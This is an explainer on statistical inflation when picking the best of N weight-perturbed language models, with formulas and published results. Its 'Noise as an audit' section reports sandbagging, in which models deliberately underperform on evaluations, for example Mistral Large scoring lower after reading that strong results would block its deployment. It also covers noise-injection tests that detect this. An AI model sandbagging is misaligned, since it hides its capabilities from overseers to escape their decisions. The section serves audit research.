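# Separating perturbation randomness from evaluation-set randomness when estimating best-of-N performance of language models

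## What does it mean to take the best of N perturbed language models?

A large language model's output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Perturbing a model means making small random changes to these weights, which produces a model that behaves a little differently. Taking the best of N perturbed models means making N such models, giving them all the same questions, and keeping the one that answers the most correctly.

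The winner's score depends on luck in both the random changes drawn and the questions on the test. Luck in the questions inflates the winner's score, so the winner usually does worse on fresh questions. A *perturbation* is a random change to a model that stays the same for every prompt, where a prompt is the text of a question as the model receives it. A *candidate* is one perturbed version of the model. N is the number of candidates, and n is the number of prompts each of them answers. Those n prompts make up the *prompt pool*.

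### RandOpt

Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that random guessing works surprisingly well for finding good weights for a large neural network when the guesses start from a pretrained model. Random guessing had long had a reputation as hopeless for this task. Their procedure, RandOpt, has four steps.

1. Draw N random seeds. Each seed generates a vector ε with one standard normal draw for every weight in the model, and each seed also gets a noise scale σ from a short list (0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 in the main experiments). If θ stands for the original weights, the candidate's weights are θ + σε. Nobody has to store the candidate, since the seed and the scale are enough to rebuild it.
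2. Let every candidate answer every prompt in the pool. Its average mark is its *measured score*.
3. Keep the K candidates with the highest measured scores.
4. When a new question arrives, let all K answer it and return the most common answer.

The method uses no gradients, and no candidate depends on any other, so the work can run in parallel. On a cluster of 200 GH200 chips, a run with N = 2,000 took 3.2 minutes. The original code restarts the random number generator with the same seed for each block of weights, so blocks of the same shape receive identical noise. Gan and Isola compared this with independent noise on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The shared noise gave 54.0% and the independent noise 55.6%, so sharing noise probably matters little.

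Their main results use N = 5,000 and K = 50, and several other experiments use N between 1,000 and 3,000. The prompt pool is the first 200 examples of each task's training set. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that a run with N = 5,000 requires a million generated answers. The compute needed grows with N times n, which is a strong reason to keep the pool small. Some later papers use fewer candidates or prompts. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) tunes its noise scale with 100 candidates on 200 prompts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a pool of 32 items, then scores the 20 best candidates on 64 others. Different papers call the pool a training set, a selection set or, in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026), a support set.

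With K = 1 the vote disappears and RandOpt returns a single model, the candidate with the highest measured score. This is "best of N" in the literal sense, and Gan and Isola themselves describe their search phase as "essentially Best-of-N in weight-space". It is cheaper to run than a vote of 50, because each query needs one answer instead of 50, but it is also weaker. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the test accuracies are:

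| Benchmark | Unperturbed model | K = 1 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 43.2% | 48.5% | 59.7% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 58.8% | 67.9% | 76.4% |

The single best candidate therefore accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and about half of the gain on GSM8K. The rest comes from combining it with the other 49 candidates in a vote.

### Perturbing the outputs instead of the weights

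One possible explanation for these gains is that the region around a trained model's weights is full of better models. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by leaving the weights unchanged and perturbing the logits, the raw scores a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary before each new token. Each candidate gets one random Gaussian bias per vocabulary entry and adds these same biases to the logits at every step of every answer. Decoding is greedy, so the token with the highest total always comes next. One candidate's biases might slightly raise the logit for "therefore" and slightly lower the logit for "7" on every prompt. Scoring, selection and voting are the same as in RandOpt.

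Logit biases work about as well as changing every weight. On MATH-500, with the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, N = 1,000 and K = 50, logit biases raise accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while weight noise raises it to 74.7%. That gap overstates the difference, since weight noise reaches 80.7% with N = 5,000. Dufour and colleagues ran a better comparison, using the original RandOpt code and N = 5,000 for both methods. Across 28 model-task pairs, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22, and each did better on three of the other six.

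Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection on a small labelled set, and voting. On strong models, variety and voting account for much of the gain. Sampling 50 answers from the unmodified OLMo model and taking the majority gives 77.7% on MATH-500 without any selection. Selection contributes more on weaker models because it discards unreliable candidates before they vote. These results show that the gains don't require useful structure near the trained weights, though they don't rule it out.

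Part of the gain also comes from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. Gan and Isola broke down the gain from a 50-model vote on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Questions the original model had solved, but in a format the strict checker rejected, contributed 19.0 percentage points, and questions it had got wrong contributed 12.3. A formatting fix still counts as a real improvement when estimating performance, provided the same checker marks the new prompts.

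At K = 1 there is no vote, so much of this explanation does not apply. Only selection among differing candidates remains, and it can help only if a candidate's behaviour on the pool carries over to other prompts. This is why a perturbation is defined as staying fixed across prompts. Dufour and colleagues prove that if the noise is instead fresh for every prompt, as in ordinary random sampling of answers, a candidate's high score gives no information about its next answer, so selecting it changes nothing. How far the differences between fixed perturbations carry over has to be measured.

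### Three sources of randomness

Repeating the whole search from scratch will give a different winning score. *Perturbation randomness* is the part of that variation due to which N perturbations the seeds produced, and *evaluation-set randomness* is the part due to which n prompts were in the pool. The answers themselves may also be random, since most language models sample their tokens and can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time.

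For a single model, without any search, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the last two under the names data noise (which questions) and prediction noise (which answers). They add up:

total variance = variance across questions of the expected mark + average over questions of the variance from answering again

Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Rerunning the test would reproduce the two-point lead every time. But if the questions are a random draw from a larger stock, the number A gets right has a standard deviation of 5, so the lead is weak evidence that B is better. Wang warns that no number of repeated runs on the same questions can reveal data noise. A search over perturbations that always uses the same pool of questions has the same problem.

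A best-of-N search tries to find a good weight perturbation, which affects every answer its candidate gives, whereas an unlucky token affects only one answer. Wang counts the random seeds of training as a further source of prediction noise. Weight perturbations could be classified the same way, but this would hide the differences between candidates that the search is trying to detect.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness from answer sampling, and the released RandOpt code decodes greedily. But Gan and Isola made the maps of perturbed models elsewhere in *Neural Thickets* at temperature 1, sampling from the model's unmodified token probabilities, so some of the scatter in those maps comes from chance in single answers. This sampling noise can be large. When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH-500, the standard error from answer sampling was typically more than twice the standard error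 from questions.

### Three quantities under one name

"Best-of-N performance" can refer to three different numbers. M is a candidate's measured score on the pool, and T is its *true score*, the average it would get on new prompts of the same kind (and over repeated answers, if its answers are sampled).

| Quantity | In symbols | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best measured score | the largest M among the N candidates | How high did any candidate score on these n prompts? |
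| True score of the chosen candidate | the T of the candidate with the largest M | How well will the selected model do on new prompts? |
| Best true score | the largest T among the N candidates | How good is the best model in the set, whether or not the search picked it? |

The search results include only the best measured score. Estimating the true score of the chosen candidate or the best true score among all candidates requires extra data or a statistical model. The chosen candidate's true score matters to someone who plans to deploy it, and the best true score shows how good a model random perturbation can produce. The best true score is higher than the chosen candidate's true score whenever the search has picked the wrong candidate, and otherwise the two are equal. The *inflation* is the best measured score minus the true score of the chosen candidate. It is positive on average because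 the search favours candidates whose measured scores on the pool happen to exceed their true scores.

New perturbations change all three quantities. A new evaluation pool does not change the best true score, and it changes the chosen candidate's true score only if a different candidate wins. It can change the best measured score even if the same candidate wins.

Confusing the best measured score with the chosen candidate's true score leads to wrong conclusions about the effect of increasing N. Gan and Isola note that the top candidate's score on the training set cannot fall as N grows, by construction. This would hold even if all the candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. The chosen candidate's true score, however, may fall as N grows.

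If the pool contains every question that matters, a candidate's measured score is its true score, apart from randomness in sampling answers. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and a list of specific open problems. Most benchmarks don't contain every question that matters, since people care about the ability the score is meant to measure.

### The best model and the best answer

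Best-of-N is also the name of a much more familiar procedure, which leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers to each prompt, and keeps the best one. When an exact checker marks the answers, the share of prompts with at least one correct answer is called pass@N, or pass@k in most of the literature. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where a program counts as correct if it passes its unit tests. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

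The difference is where the maximum is taken. In the table, three candidates each answer four prompts, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The true scores in the last column are invented, and in practice they would be unknown.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 40% |
| Candidate B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 45% |
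| Candidate C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 35% |
| At least one right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | |

To find the best of N perturbed models, we average each row and take the largest average. Candidate A has the largest, with a measured score of 50%. Its true score is 40%, so the inflation is 10 points. Candidate B has the best true score, 45%, but the search did not select it.

The three rows could also be three answers that one unchanged model gave to each prompt. Pass@3 takes the largest entry in each column and averages them, which gives the 75% in the bottom row. Under this reading, the order of the answers within a column is arbitrary, so swapping the entries of A and C under prompt 3 leaves pass@3 at 75%. If A is a candidate, the same swap raises its measured score from 50% to 75%.

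That is also why pass@N is not inflated. Each column contributes a 1 if N attempts were enough for that prompt and a 0 otherwise. If the prompts are drawn at random, the average across columns is an unbiased estimate of how often N attempts suffice. The choice of prompts still adds variance, with a standard error of about 3.6 points for a score of 70.2% on 164 problems, but it doesn't raise the estimate on average. For perturbed models, the maximum is taken after averaging over prompts, so it tends to select models whose averages are high partly because of which prompts were drawn.

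Chen and colleagues had to avoid a different bias. Estimating the chance p of a correct answer from a few attempts and plugging it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. They instead draw m answers per problem, with m at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of the m include at least one correct answer. This chance is 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The checker also has to be exact. If a fallible reward model picks the best answer and its own rating serves as the score, the selection favours answers that the model overrates, and adding prompts doesn't remove this bias.

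The name "best-of-N" can be confusing even within one paper, because it has more than one meaning. The results table in *Neural Thickets* has a row called "Best-of-N", which a footnote defines as pass@k with k = 50, not as the score of the best perturbed model. But the results don't seem to fit that definition. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the row reports 19.5%, while a majority vote over sampled answers scores 30.8%. A majority vote can be correct only if at least one answer is correct, so pass@50 can't be lower than the majority-vote score on the same 50 answers. Either the rows come from different sampling settings or the footnote is wrong.

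### Noise as an audit

Auditors care about the best of N perturbed models because a model may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse on an evaluation than it could. Random noise may disrupt whatever holds the model back while leaving its ability mostly intact. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) therefore treat a marked gain under noise as a sign of hidden ability. To interpret such a gain, auditors need to know how large a gain luck alone can produce.

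Their test raises the noise scale from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeats the sweep five times with new noise, and divides the highest score by the score without noise. This is a best-of-N search over roughly 500 candidates, so we should expect a ratio somewhat above 1 even if noise never helps. In their experiments, the ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models.

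Luck cannot plausibly explain the large ratios. In one setting, Mistral Large found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and it scored 66.6% on 30 GSM8K problems. Two of its noisy versions solved all 30. If each answer had a two-thirds chance of being right, even a search over 500 candidates would produce a perfect score only about once in 400 searches. The small ratios are harder to interpret, because the lowest value for a sandbagging model is just above the highest value for an ordinary one.

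The audit also rests on a disputed assumption. Tice and colleagues assume that noise should only rarely produce a substantial improvement in a model that is already showing its true capabilities. RandOpt's results count against this. Its single best candidate on GSM8K scored 67.9%, against 58.8% for the unperturbed model, a ratio of 1.15 on test questions that were not used for selection. Gan and Isola argue that sandbagging does not explain their gains. Their best evidence is the OLMo3-7B base model, whose training data and recipe are public. RandOpt with a vote of 50 raised its MATH-500 score from 31.3% to 59.3%. If they are right, a real gain is not necessarily a sign of concealment. The audit also has not yet been shown to work under blind conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), noise-based testing looked promising only after the game had ended, when the investigators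 already knew which models were sandbagging.

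## Why does a finite set of prompts make the best score too high?

Suppose 1,000 perturbed versions of a model all have a true score of exactly 60%, and all answer the same 200 prompts. Each perturbation turns some wrong answers right and about as many right answers wrong, so the measured scores still differ. If each pair of candidates differs in correctness on 20% of the prompts, the top measured score will average about 67%, which is 7 points above every candidate's true score.

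Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The name seems to come from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With four options it averages 1.03, and with ten, 1.54.

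The effect can be large when there are many options and little data on each. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) simulated 1,000 web advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50% and each shown to 100 visitors. The highest observed click rate exceeded the true rate by more than 15 percentage points on average.

### The general inequality

The best measured score is too high on average even when candidates differ in quality, as they normally do. The proof assumes only that measured scores are unbiased, meaning that each candidate's measured score averages to its true score over many random draws of the prompt pool.

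Ben-Haim gives a short version of the proof. Hold the candidates fixed. Call the candidate with the highest measured score the winner, and the candidate with the highest true score the best. Whatever the pool,

M(winner) ≥ M(best)

because no candidate has a higher measured score than the winner. Now average both sides over all the pools that could have come up. The winner may change from pool to pool, but the best candidate stays the same, so M(best) averages out to T(best). No candidate has a higher true score than the best one, so

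average of M(winner) ≥ T(best) ≥ average of T(winner)

The expected inflation is the gap between the two ends of this chain, and it cannot be negative. Part of it arises because the best measured score is higher on average than the best true score, and the rest because the search sometimes picks a candidate that doesn't have the best true score.

van Hasselt also proves when the overshoot is zero: every candidate with the highest true score must be certain to get the highest measured score too. With 1,000 similar candidates and a few hundred prompts, that will practically never happen.

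This proof requires the pool to be a random sample of the prompts that matter, but the errors don't have to be normal, independent or equally large. RandOpt's pool comes from a training set, and the test questions may be harder. Cendra and colleagues found that their candidates scored about ten points lower on GSM8K's test questions than on validation questions from the same source as the pool. The gap was the same for good and bad candidates, so it comes from the difficulty of the questions and not from selection. Subtracting a test score from a pool score therefore doesn't measure inflation unless the two sets are equally hard.

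The inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. Under a general bound that van Hasselt cites, the best measured score can exceed the best true score by up to √(N − 1) standard deviations of the errors, or 31.6 for 1,000 candidates. If the errors are normal and independent, the excess is at most 3.24 standard deviations. A useful estimate therefore depends on how the errors are distributed and whether they are independent.

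### Shared error and ranking noise

A pool may happen to contain many easy prompts, which raises every candidate's score together. It may also happen to contain many prompts that suit one candidate, which raises that candidate's score relative to the others. Only this second kind of luck can affect which candidate wins.

Smith and Winkler compare independent and matching errors using two equally good options, an example that Ben-Haim reproduces. Each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability, and the decision maker picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, the chosen option has a 75% chance of being overestimated, because only one of the two estimates needs to be too high. If the errors always match, that chance is 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average.

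For perturbed models, write the measured score of candidate i as

M_i = T_i + C + η_i

where C is the *shared error*, the average error across all the candidates that the perturbations could produce, and η_i is whatever error candidate i has beyond that. C adds the same amount to every score, so it leaves the ranking alone. The standard deviation of η_i is the *ranking noise*, ω.

True scores are unknown, so C and η_i can't be observed. But C cancels when one measured score is subtracted from another:

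M_i − M_j = (T_i − T_j) + (η_i − η_j)

If the η's are independent, the error in this difference has variance 2ω². There is also a second way to get the same variance. Let d be +1 on a prompt that only candidate i answers correctly, −1 on a prompt that only candidate j answers correctly, and 0 on all other prompts. M_i − M_j is the average of d over n prompts, and its variance is the variance of d divided by n. Setting the two expressions equal gives

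ω² = ½ × (variance of d across prompts) / n

This formula comes from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), which studies language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version. The algebra is the same when the candidates are perturbed weights instead of instructions.

As a running example, suppose a model's candidates have an average true score of 60%, n = 200, and two candidates differ in correctness on 20% of prompts. Then d² is 1 on 20% of prompts and 0 on the rest, so the variance of d is about 0.20. (The exact variance subtracts the square of the difference in true scores, which is less than 0.01 for a gap of a few points.) Half of 0.20, divided by 200, gives ω² = 0.0005, or 5 in squared percentage points, so ω is about 2.2 percentage points.

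The usual standard error for a score of 60% on 200 prompts is larger, about 3.5 points. This is a variance of 12 squared points, of which 7 come from the shared error and 5 from ranking noise. Using 3.5 points instead of 2.2 in the formulas below would exaggerate the inflation. But 3.5 would be the right figure if each candidate answered a separate sample of 200 prompts, as in the advertisement simulation, where each visitor's response counted towards only one advertisement. Giving all candidates the same prompts therefore reduces the inflation and makes the choice more accurate.

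Shared error still affects the reported number. It averages zero over many pools, but its standard deviation is about 2.6 points, so a single pool typically shifts the best measured score up or down by about that much. Scoring the unperturbed model on the same prompts and reporting the difference removes much of this shift, since easy prompts are mostly easy for that model too. The inflation remains because the unperturbed model was not selected for its luck on this pool.

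If the candidates sample their answers, an unlucky token usually lowers only one candidate's score. This randomness therefore adds to ω and inflates the best score further.

### How large the inflation is

We can calculate the inflation in four steps from three assumptions. First, the true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the true spread. Second, the η's are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation ω, and they don't depend on the true scores. Third, the shared error averages zero.

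1. Let S_i = T_i + η_i, which is the measured score without the shared error. S_i is normal with mean μ and variance τ² + ω².
2. The largest of N independent standard normal draws averages κ_N, by definition. The largest S therefore averages μ + κ_N √(τ² + ω²). Adding C doesn't change the average, so this is also the expected best measured score.
3. Given a candidate's S, its true score averages μ + h(S − μ), where h = τ² / (τ² + ω²). In words, if 40% of the variance in S comes from real differences, then on average 40% of any candidate's lead is real.
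4. The search picks the winner using only the S's, so step 3 holds for the winner as well. Its true score averages μ + h κ_N √(τ² + ω²), which simplifies to μ + κ_N τ² / √(τ² + ω²).

The inflation is the result of step 2 minus the result of step 4. The best true score is the largest of N normal draws with standard deviation τ, so it follows from the definition of κ_N.

The table gives all four results. The last column uses the running example with τ = 2 points and N = 1,000, so κ_N is 3.24 and √(τ² + ω²) is 3.

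| | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Best measured score | μ + κ_N √(τ² + ω²) | 60% + 9.7 points |
| True score of the chosen candidate | μ + κ_N τ² / √(τ² + ω²) | 60% + 4.3 points |
| Best true score | μ + κ_N τ | 60% + 6.5 points |
| Inflation | κ_N ω² / √(τ² + ω²) | 5.4 points |

Hu and Tang prove the results for the measured score, the chosen candidate and the inflation, allowing for shared error. Without shared error, step 3 is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders have long used to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

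In the running example, the search finds a candidate whose true score is 4.3 points above average. But its measured lead is more than twice that, and the set also contained a candidate that was 2.2 points better than the one selected.

If τ is zero, the formula for the best measured score gives the 7.2 points of luck from the start of this section. That is about three quarters of the 9.7 points measured when the candidates differ, so a high best score is weak evidence that any candidate is good. The inflation falls from 7.2 points to 5.4 when candidates differ, because the highest score more often goes to a candidate that is actually better.

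Smith and Winkler saw the same pattern when they moved their three options further apart, but an error in their simulation made the overestimate shrink too fast. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22. When they differ by two, it is 0.21, not 0.05, even though the decision maker then picks the best option 92% of the time.

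### More candidates or more prompts

The next table shows the running example with different values of N and n. Scores are in points above the candidates' average true score, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| N | n | Best measured score | True score of the chosen candidate | Best true score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
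| 1,000 | 200 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 15.9 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The formulas depend on N only through κ_N, which grows slowly, from 3.24 at 1,000 candidates to 3.68 at 5,000. The common approximation √(2 ln N) is too high at these sizes. It gives 3.72 for N = 1,000, and Hu and Tang warn that it holds only for large numbers of candidates. Because κ_N multiplies both the inflation and the winner's measured lead, the inflated share of that lead is the same at every N, and is five ninths in the running example.

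The number of prompts changes that share. With few prompts, ω is much larger than τ, and the inflation is roughly κ_N ω, which shrinks as 1/√n. With enough prompts, ω is much smaller than τ, and the inflation is roughly κ_N ω² / τ, which shrinks as 1/n. Cutting the pool from 200 prompts to 50 raises the best measured score by 6 points, even though the chosen model is worse.

This affects how to divide a fixed number of answers between candidates and prompts. With RandOpt's usual million answers (5,000 candidates on 200 prompts), the chosen candidate in the running example is truly 4.9 points above average. Using 1,000 candidates on 1,000 prompts instead would give a candidate truly 5.8 points above average and reduce the inflation from 6.1 points to 1.4. The best split depends on τ and ω, which have to be estimated from data, and on whether 1,000 labelled prompts are available.

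### When true scores are not normal

The formulas use a single number, τ, to describe the true scores, but the winner comes from the top of the distribution, which τ may describe poorly. In the table below, τ is about 2 points and ω² is 5 in every row, and only the shape of the distribution changes. Scores are again in points above the average of all 1,000 candidates.

| True scores of the candidates | Best measured score | True score of the chosen candidate | Inflation |
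|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.7 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 950 with a spread of 1 point, and 50 that are 8 points worse | 8.3 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 990 equally good, and 10 that are 20 points better | 23.2 | 19.8 | 3.4 |

In the middle row, most of the spread comes from 50 damaged models that cannot win. The models that could win barely differ, so which one comes first is a matter of luck, and the normal formula overstates the winner's true lead by a factor of 2.5. In the last row, ten excellent models beat all the others, and luck affects only which of the ten comes first.

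Hu and Tang found distributions of the damaged kind among rewritten instructions, where an occasional rewrite scored very badly. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a normal distribution, was as high as 7.6. Hu and Tang then tested predictions of the real share of the winner's lead (h in step 3) across nine combinations of model, task and software, with pools of 8 to 256 items. The normal formula was off by 0.064 on average, and using the actual distribution of true effects cut the error to 0.034. In the running example, an error of 0.064 would shift the winner's estimated true lead by about 0.6 points, which is tolerable for a rough estimate. Where the tails were heavy, the normal formula overstated the winners' reliability.

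That result may not hold for perturbed weights. RandOpt mixes three noise scales, so the combined distribution of true scores may not be normal even if the distribution at each scale is.

Mixed scales can also break the assumption that ω is the same for every candidate. Suppose gentle perturbations have a true score of 60% and an ω of 1 point, while rough perturbations have a true score of 58% and an ω of 3 points. With one candidate of each kind, the gentle one measures higher about 74% of the time, and the selected candidate's true score averages 59.5%. With 500 of each kind, the highest measured score is about 63% among the gentle candidates and 67% among the rough ones. The search then almost always selects a rough candidate, so the selected candidate's true score falls to 58%. A larger search can therefore produce a worse model, which is impossible under the formulas with a single ω.

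Each perturbation is drawn separately at random, so once the pool is fixed, the measured scores are independent draws from one distribution, though that distribution may have several peaks. Gan and Isola scored perturbed models on seven tasks and found that they fell into clusters with similar strengths. If candidates in a cluster also succeed on the same prompts within a task, a pool could inflate the scores of a whole cluster at once, and the normal curve would then describe the ranking noise poorly.

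### Extreme accuracies and ties

The normal curve is also a poor approximation when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right. For example, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used by Cendra and colleagues solves 0.35% of Countdown test questions, and a Qwen model used by Hu and Tang already solves 95% of GSM8K.

Suppose 1,000 equally good candidates, each with a true score of 1%, are tested on 200 prompts and, for simplicity, their errors are independent. A typical candidate gets 2 prompts right. The top scorer gets 6.6 right on average according to the normal formula, but 7.9 according to the exact binomial calculation. The best score is therefore inflated by 2.9 percentage points rather than 2.3, because the distribution of counts near zero has a longer upper tail than the normal curve.

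At a true score of 99%, the formula instead overestimates the best score, predicting 202.6 correct answers on 200 prompts. About 13% of the candidates get all 200 right, so the best measured score is 100% and the inflation is 1 point.

More than a hundred candidates then tie for first place. Ties also occur at ordinary accuracies when the pool is small, because a pool of n prompts allows only n + 1 different scores. In the running example, with 1,000 candidates and 200 prompts, about 1.3 candidates share the top score on average. With a pool of 32 items, the size used in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, the average would be about 2.5.

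A tie doesn't change the best measured score, but it leaves the choice of model to the tie-breaking rule. Picking at random among the tied candidates is harmless, but picking the first one in the list may not be, because the list can be ordered systematically. Gan and Isola's pseudocode for RandOpt assigns noise scales to candidates in consecutive blocks. If the scales run from smallest to largest, keeping the first of the tied candidates favours the smallest perturbations.

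## How large has the inflation been in experiments?

With pools of 200 prompts, the best perturbed model in a search has scored roughly 2 to 9 points too high. With 16 prompts, in experiments that changed a model's instructions instead of its weights, the excess was 13 to 20 points. Few researchers have set out to measure inflation, so some of these figures are calculated from published scores.

### Allowing for harder test questions

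Cendra and colleagues ran RandOpt on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. They scored every candidate on 200 selection prompts, scored the winner on a separate test set, and repeated each search with five seeds. On MATH-500, with the 1.5-billion-weight model and 1,000 candidates, the winners averaged 63.3% on the selection prompts and 39.8% on the test set.

Most of this 23.5-point gap arises because the test set is harder than the selection prompts. The unperturbed model, which no search had selected, scored 58.0% on the selection prompts and 41.0% on the test set, a gap of 17 points. The winners scored 5.3 points higher than that model on the selection prompts and 1.2 points lower on the test set. The difference between these two changes, 6.5 points, estimates the inflation. The table shows the same calculation for the other RandOpt results on GSM8K and MATH-500, with all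 gains in points over the unperturbed model.

| Task | Model size | N | Gain on selection prompts | Gain on test set | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.5B | 200 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | 0.5B | 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 200 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 1,000 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| MATH-500 | 0.5B | 200 | 5.8 | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| MATH-500 | 1.5B | 200 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
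| MATH-500 | 1.5B | 1,000 | 5.3 | −1.2 | 6.5 |

The estimates average 3.7 points with 200 candidates and 4.4 with 1,000. The running example gives 4.6 and 5.4, so its invented inputs are at least realistic. No single row is very reliable. Chance shifts the unperturbed model's score on the selection prompts by about 2 points in either direction, and this error carries over directly into the estimate. The subtraction also assumes that a perturbation helps as much on hard questions as on easy ones.

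On Countdown, the same arithmetic gives 10 to 11 points for the two larger models, but the selection score there probably isn't plain accuracy. If each of 200 answers is marked right or wrong, an average over five runs must be a multiple of 0.1%. RandOpt's averages on GSM8K and MATH-500 are, but some on Countdown, such as 24.29%, are not, so the selection score there may include partial credit that the test score leaves out.

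### A validation set from the same source

Drawing the selection prompts and the check prompts from the same source avoids most of these problems. Cendra and colleagues did this for one search on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-weight model. They scored all 200 candidates, including the bad ones, on the selection prompts, a validation set from the same source, and the test set.

The selection score exceeded the validation score by about 1 point among the worst candidates and about 8 points among the best. All three scores rose together until the selection score reached about 80%. The selection score then climbed to 88%, but accuracy on new questions did not measurably improve, staying near 79% on the validation set and 68% on the test set.

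The selection and validation prompts were about equally hard, so an easy draw of selection prompts can't explain much of this. The unperturbed model scored 10.5 points higher on the selection prompts than on the test set, which is close to the ten-point gap between validation and test scores mentioned in the previous section.

The flat top also suggests that the true scores were not normally distributed, since under the normal model they would have kept rising with the measured scores. Quality varied among the bad candidates but hardly at all among the good ones, much as in the previous section's example with 50 damaged models.

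The 8-point figure probably doesn't apply to independent random perturbations. With 200 candidates on this task, RandOpt's winners averaged 78.7% on the selection prompts, far below the 88% reached in this run. The run more likely used Bayesian optimization, which Cendra and colleagues compared with RandOpt and whose winners averaged 84.5%. Bayesian optimization chooses each new candidate using a statistical model fitted to the scores so far. Later candidates therefore tend to resemble earlier ones that did well on the same prompts, and may benefit from the same luck. By the subtraction used in the table, its winners on this task had 6.2 points of inflation, compared with 2.3 for RandOpt's. They were also truly better, gaining 6.3 points on the test set compared with 4.4.

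### Does a larger search choose a worse model?

On MATH-500 with the 1.5-billion-weight model, Cendra and colleagues raised RandOpt's N from 200 to 1,000. The winners' mean selection score rose from 61.8% to 63.3%, while their mean test accuracy fell from 41.8% to 39.8%. Bayesian optimization had the highest selection score, 63.75%, and the second-lowest test accuracy, 40.4%. Cendra and colleagues conclude that where no better model exists nearby, a more effective search only increases overfitting.

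True quality can fall if rough perturbations have noisier scores than gentle ones. But the 2-point drop is only about 1.4 standard errors, given the scatter among five runs, so chance could easily have produced it. In the running example, going from 200 to 1,000 candidates raises the best measured score by 1.5 points and the chosen candidate's true score by 0.7. Five runs are too few to detect a 0.7-point change.

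Little of the gain in selection score carried over to the test set. Every search on this model and task raised the score on the selection prompts by 4 to 6 points, but none raised mean test accuracy by more than 1.3 points.

A very high selection score can still reflect a better model. In ten runs of Bayesian optimization on Countdown with the 3-billion-weight model, one winner reached 42.2% on the selection prompts, ten points more than the winner of the next-best run. On the test set it led that winner by 13 points, 34.5% to 21.3%. Luck on 200 prompts rarely produces a ten-point lead, so such a lead is good evidence of a better model. Cendra and colleagues could not find the region of weights around this winner again in later runs, even when they searched the same subspace.

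### Selected and random candidates on a 7-billion-weight model

Dufour and colleagues examined weight perturbations of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown. The best single candidate beat the unperturbed model by 11 points on the selection prompts and by 2.4 points on held-out test questions. The difference between these gains is 8.6 points of inflation. Any constant difference in difficulty between the two question sets cancels because both gains are measured against the same model. The running example would give similar inflation if its candidates did not differ at all, with 7.2 points for 1,000 candidates and 8.2 for 5,000.

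Even the remaining gain may have little to do with selection. On 200 held-out questions, the unperturbed model scored 67.7%, a sample of randomly chosen perturbations averaged 69.4%, and a sample of the top-ranked ones averaged 69.7%. Random perturbations therefore gained 1.7 points on average, and choosing the top-ranked ones added 0.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Without the random sample for comparison, the whole 2-point gain would have seemed to come from selection.

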